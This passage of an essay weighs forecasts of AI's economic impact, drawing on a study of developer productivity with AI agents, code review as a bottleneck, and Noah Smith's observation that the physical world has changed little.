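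Huxiu's *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), a Chinese article on an earlier version of the study, reports that the gains shrank at each stage. The study covered 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. Those who had adopted AI agents that worked alongside them wrote 741% more lines of code, but submitted only 65% more pull requests (proposed changes for colleagues to review) and published only 20% more releases.

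The economists estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human work that follows, such as reviewing and distributing the software. At that elasticity, unlimited AI coding would raise total output by only 26% in the CES formula with equal weights and a fixed amount of human work. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is close to the 30% they measured.

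Other data suggest that review is the main obstacle. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 companies. After companies adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, reviewers made more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision.

These results favour Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow adoption, and Erdil and Besiroglu, who expect growth to require many complementary changes. They also show that delay has causes other than a shortage of physical infrastructure, because the gains shrank even in software, which needs no mines or new factories. But people still did the later stages of the work. If AI learned to review code reliably, the ceiling would rise or disappear, and Demirer and his colleagues expect better AI to relieve some of these bottlenecks. The study therefore does not show what would happen in a company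 where AI did all the research. METR's estimate that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic is more direct evidence on this, though METR and Anthropic researchers were both very uncertain about how to interpret the underlying data.

### A world that looks much the same

Outside software, much less has changed. Smith observed in 2026 that people still travel to work, sit at computers and get paid much as before. Productivity growth has been fairly good but not remarkable, and slightly more people drive long-haul trucks than a decade ago. The main physical change he mentions is a boom in data centres.

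Smith believes that superintelligence has already arrived in some form. If so, the lack of wider change is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But AI has not yet taken over AI research or most physical work, and until it does, the other three forecasts are also consistent with little wider change. Davidson and MacAskill expect industry to lag behind software, Erdil and Besiroglu expect broad automation only around the 2040s, and Byrnes thinks superintelligence will probably appear in a world much like today's. Smith's observation mainly counts against people who thought very capable AI would transform the physical world at once.

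Smith also gives an example of why factories are hard to copy and how AI might change that. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for ASML's chip-printing machines. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Making them requires countless small techniques spread among many employees, who may not be aware of them all. An AI system can't learn these techniques by reading because nobody has written them down.

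The AI could, however, learn from camera and sensor recordings of employees at work, then suggest small improvements and see which worked. Smith imagines companies improving their production methods five times as fast this way. That would shorten the chip production loop, but only after companies had installed the sensors and made enough mirrors for the AI to learn from.

The forecasts will be easier to tell apart once AI has been doing most AI research for several years. By then, Davidson and MacAskill would expect robot, chip and electricity production to be accelerating, while Narayanan and Kapoor would expect companies and regulators to still be working out how to use the new systems.
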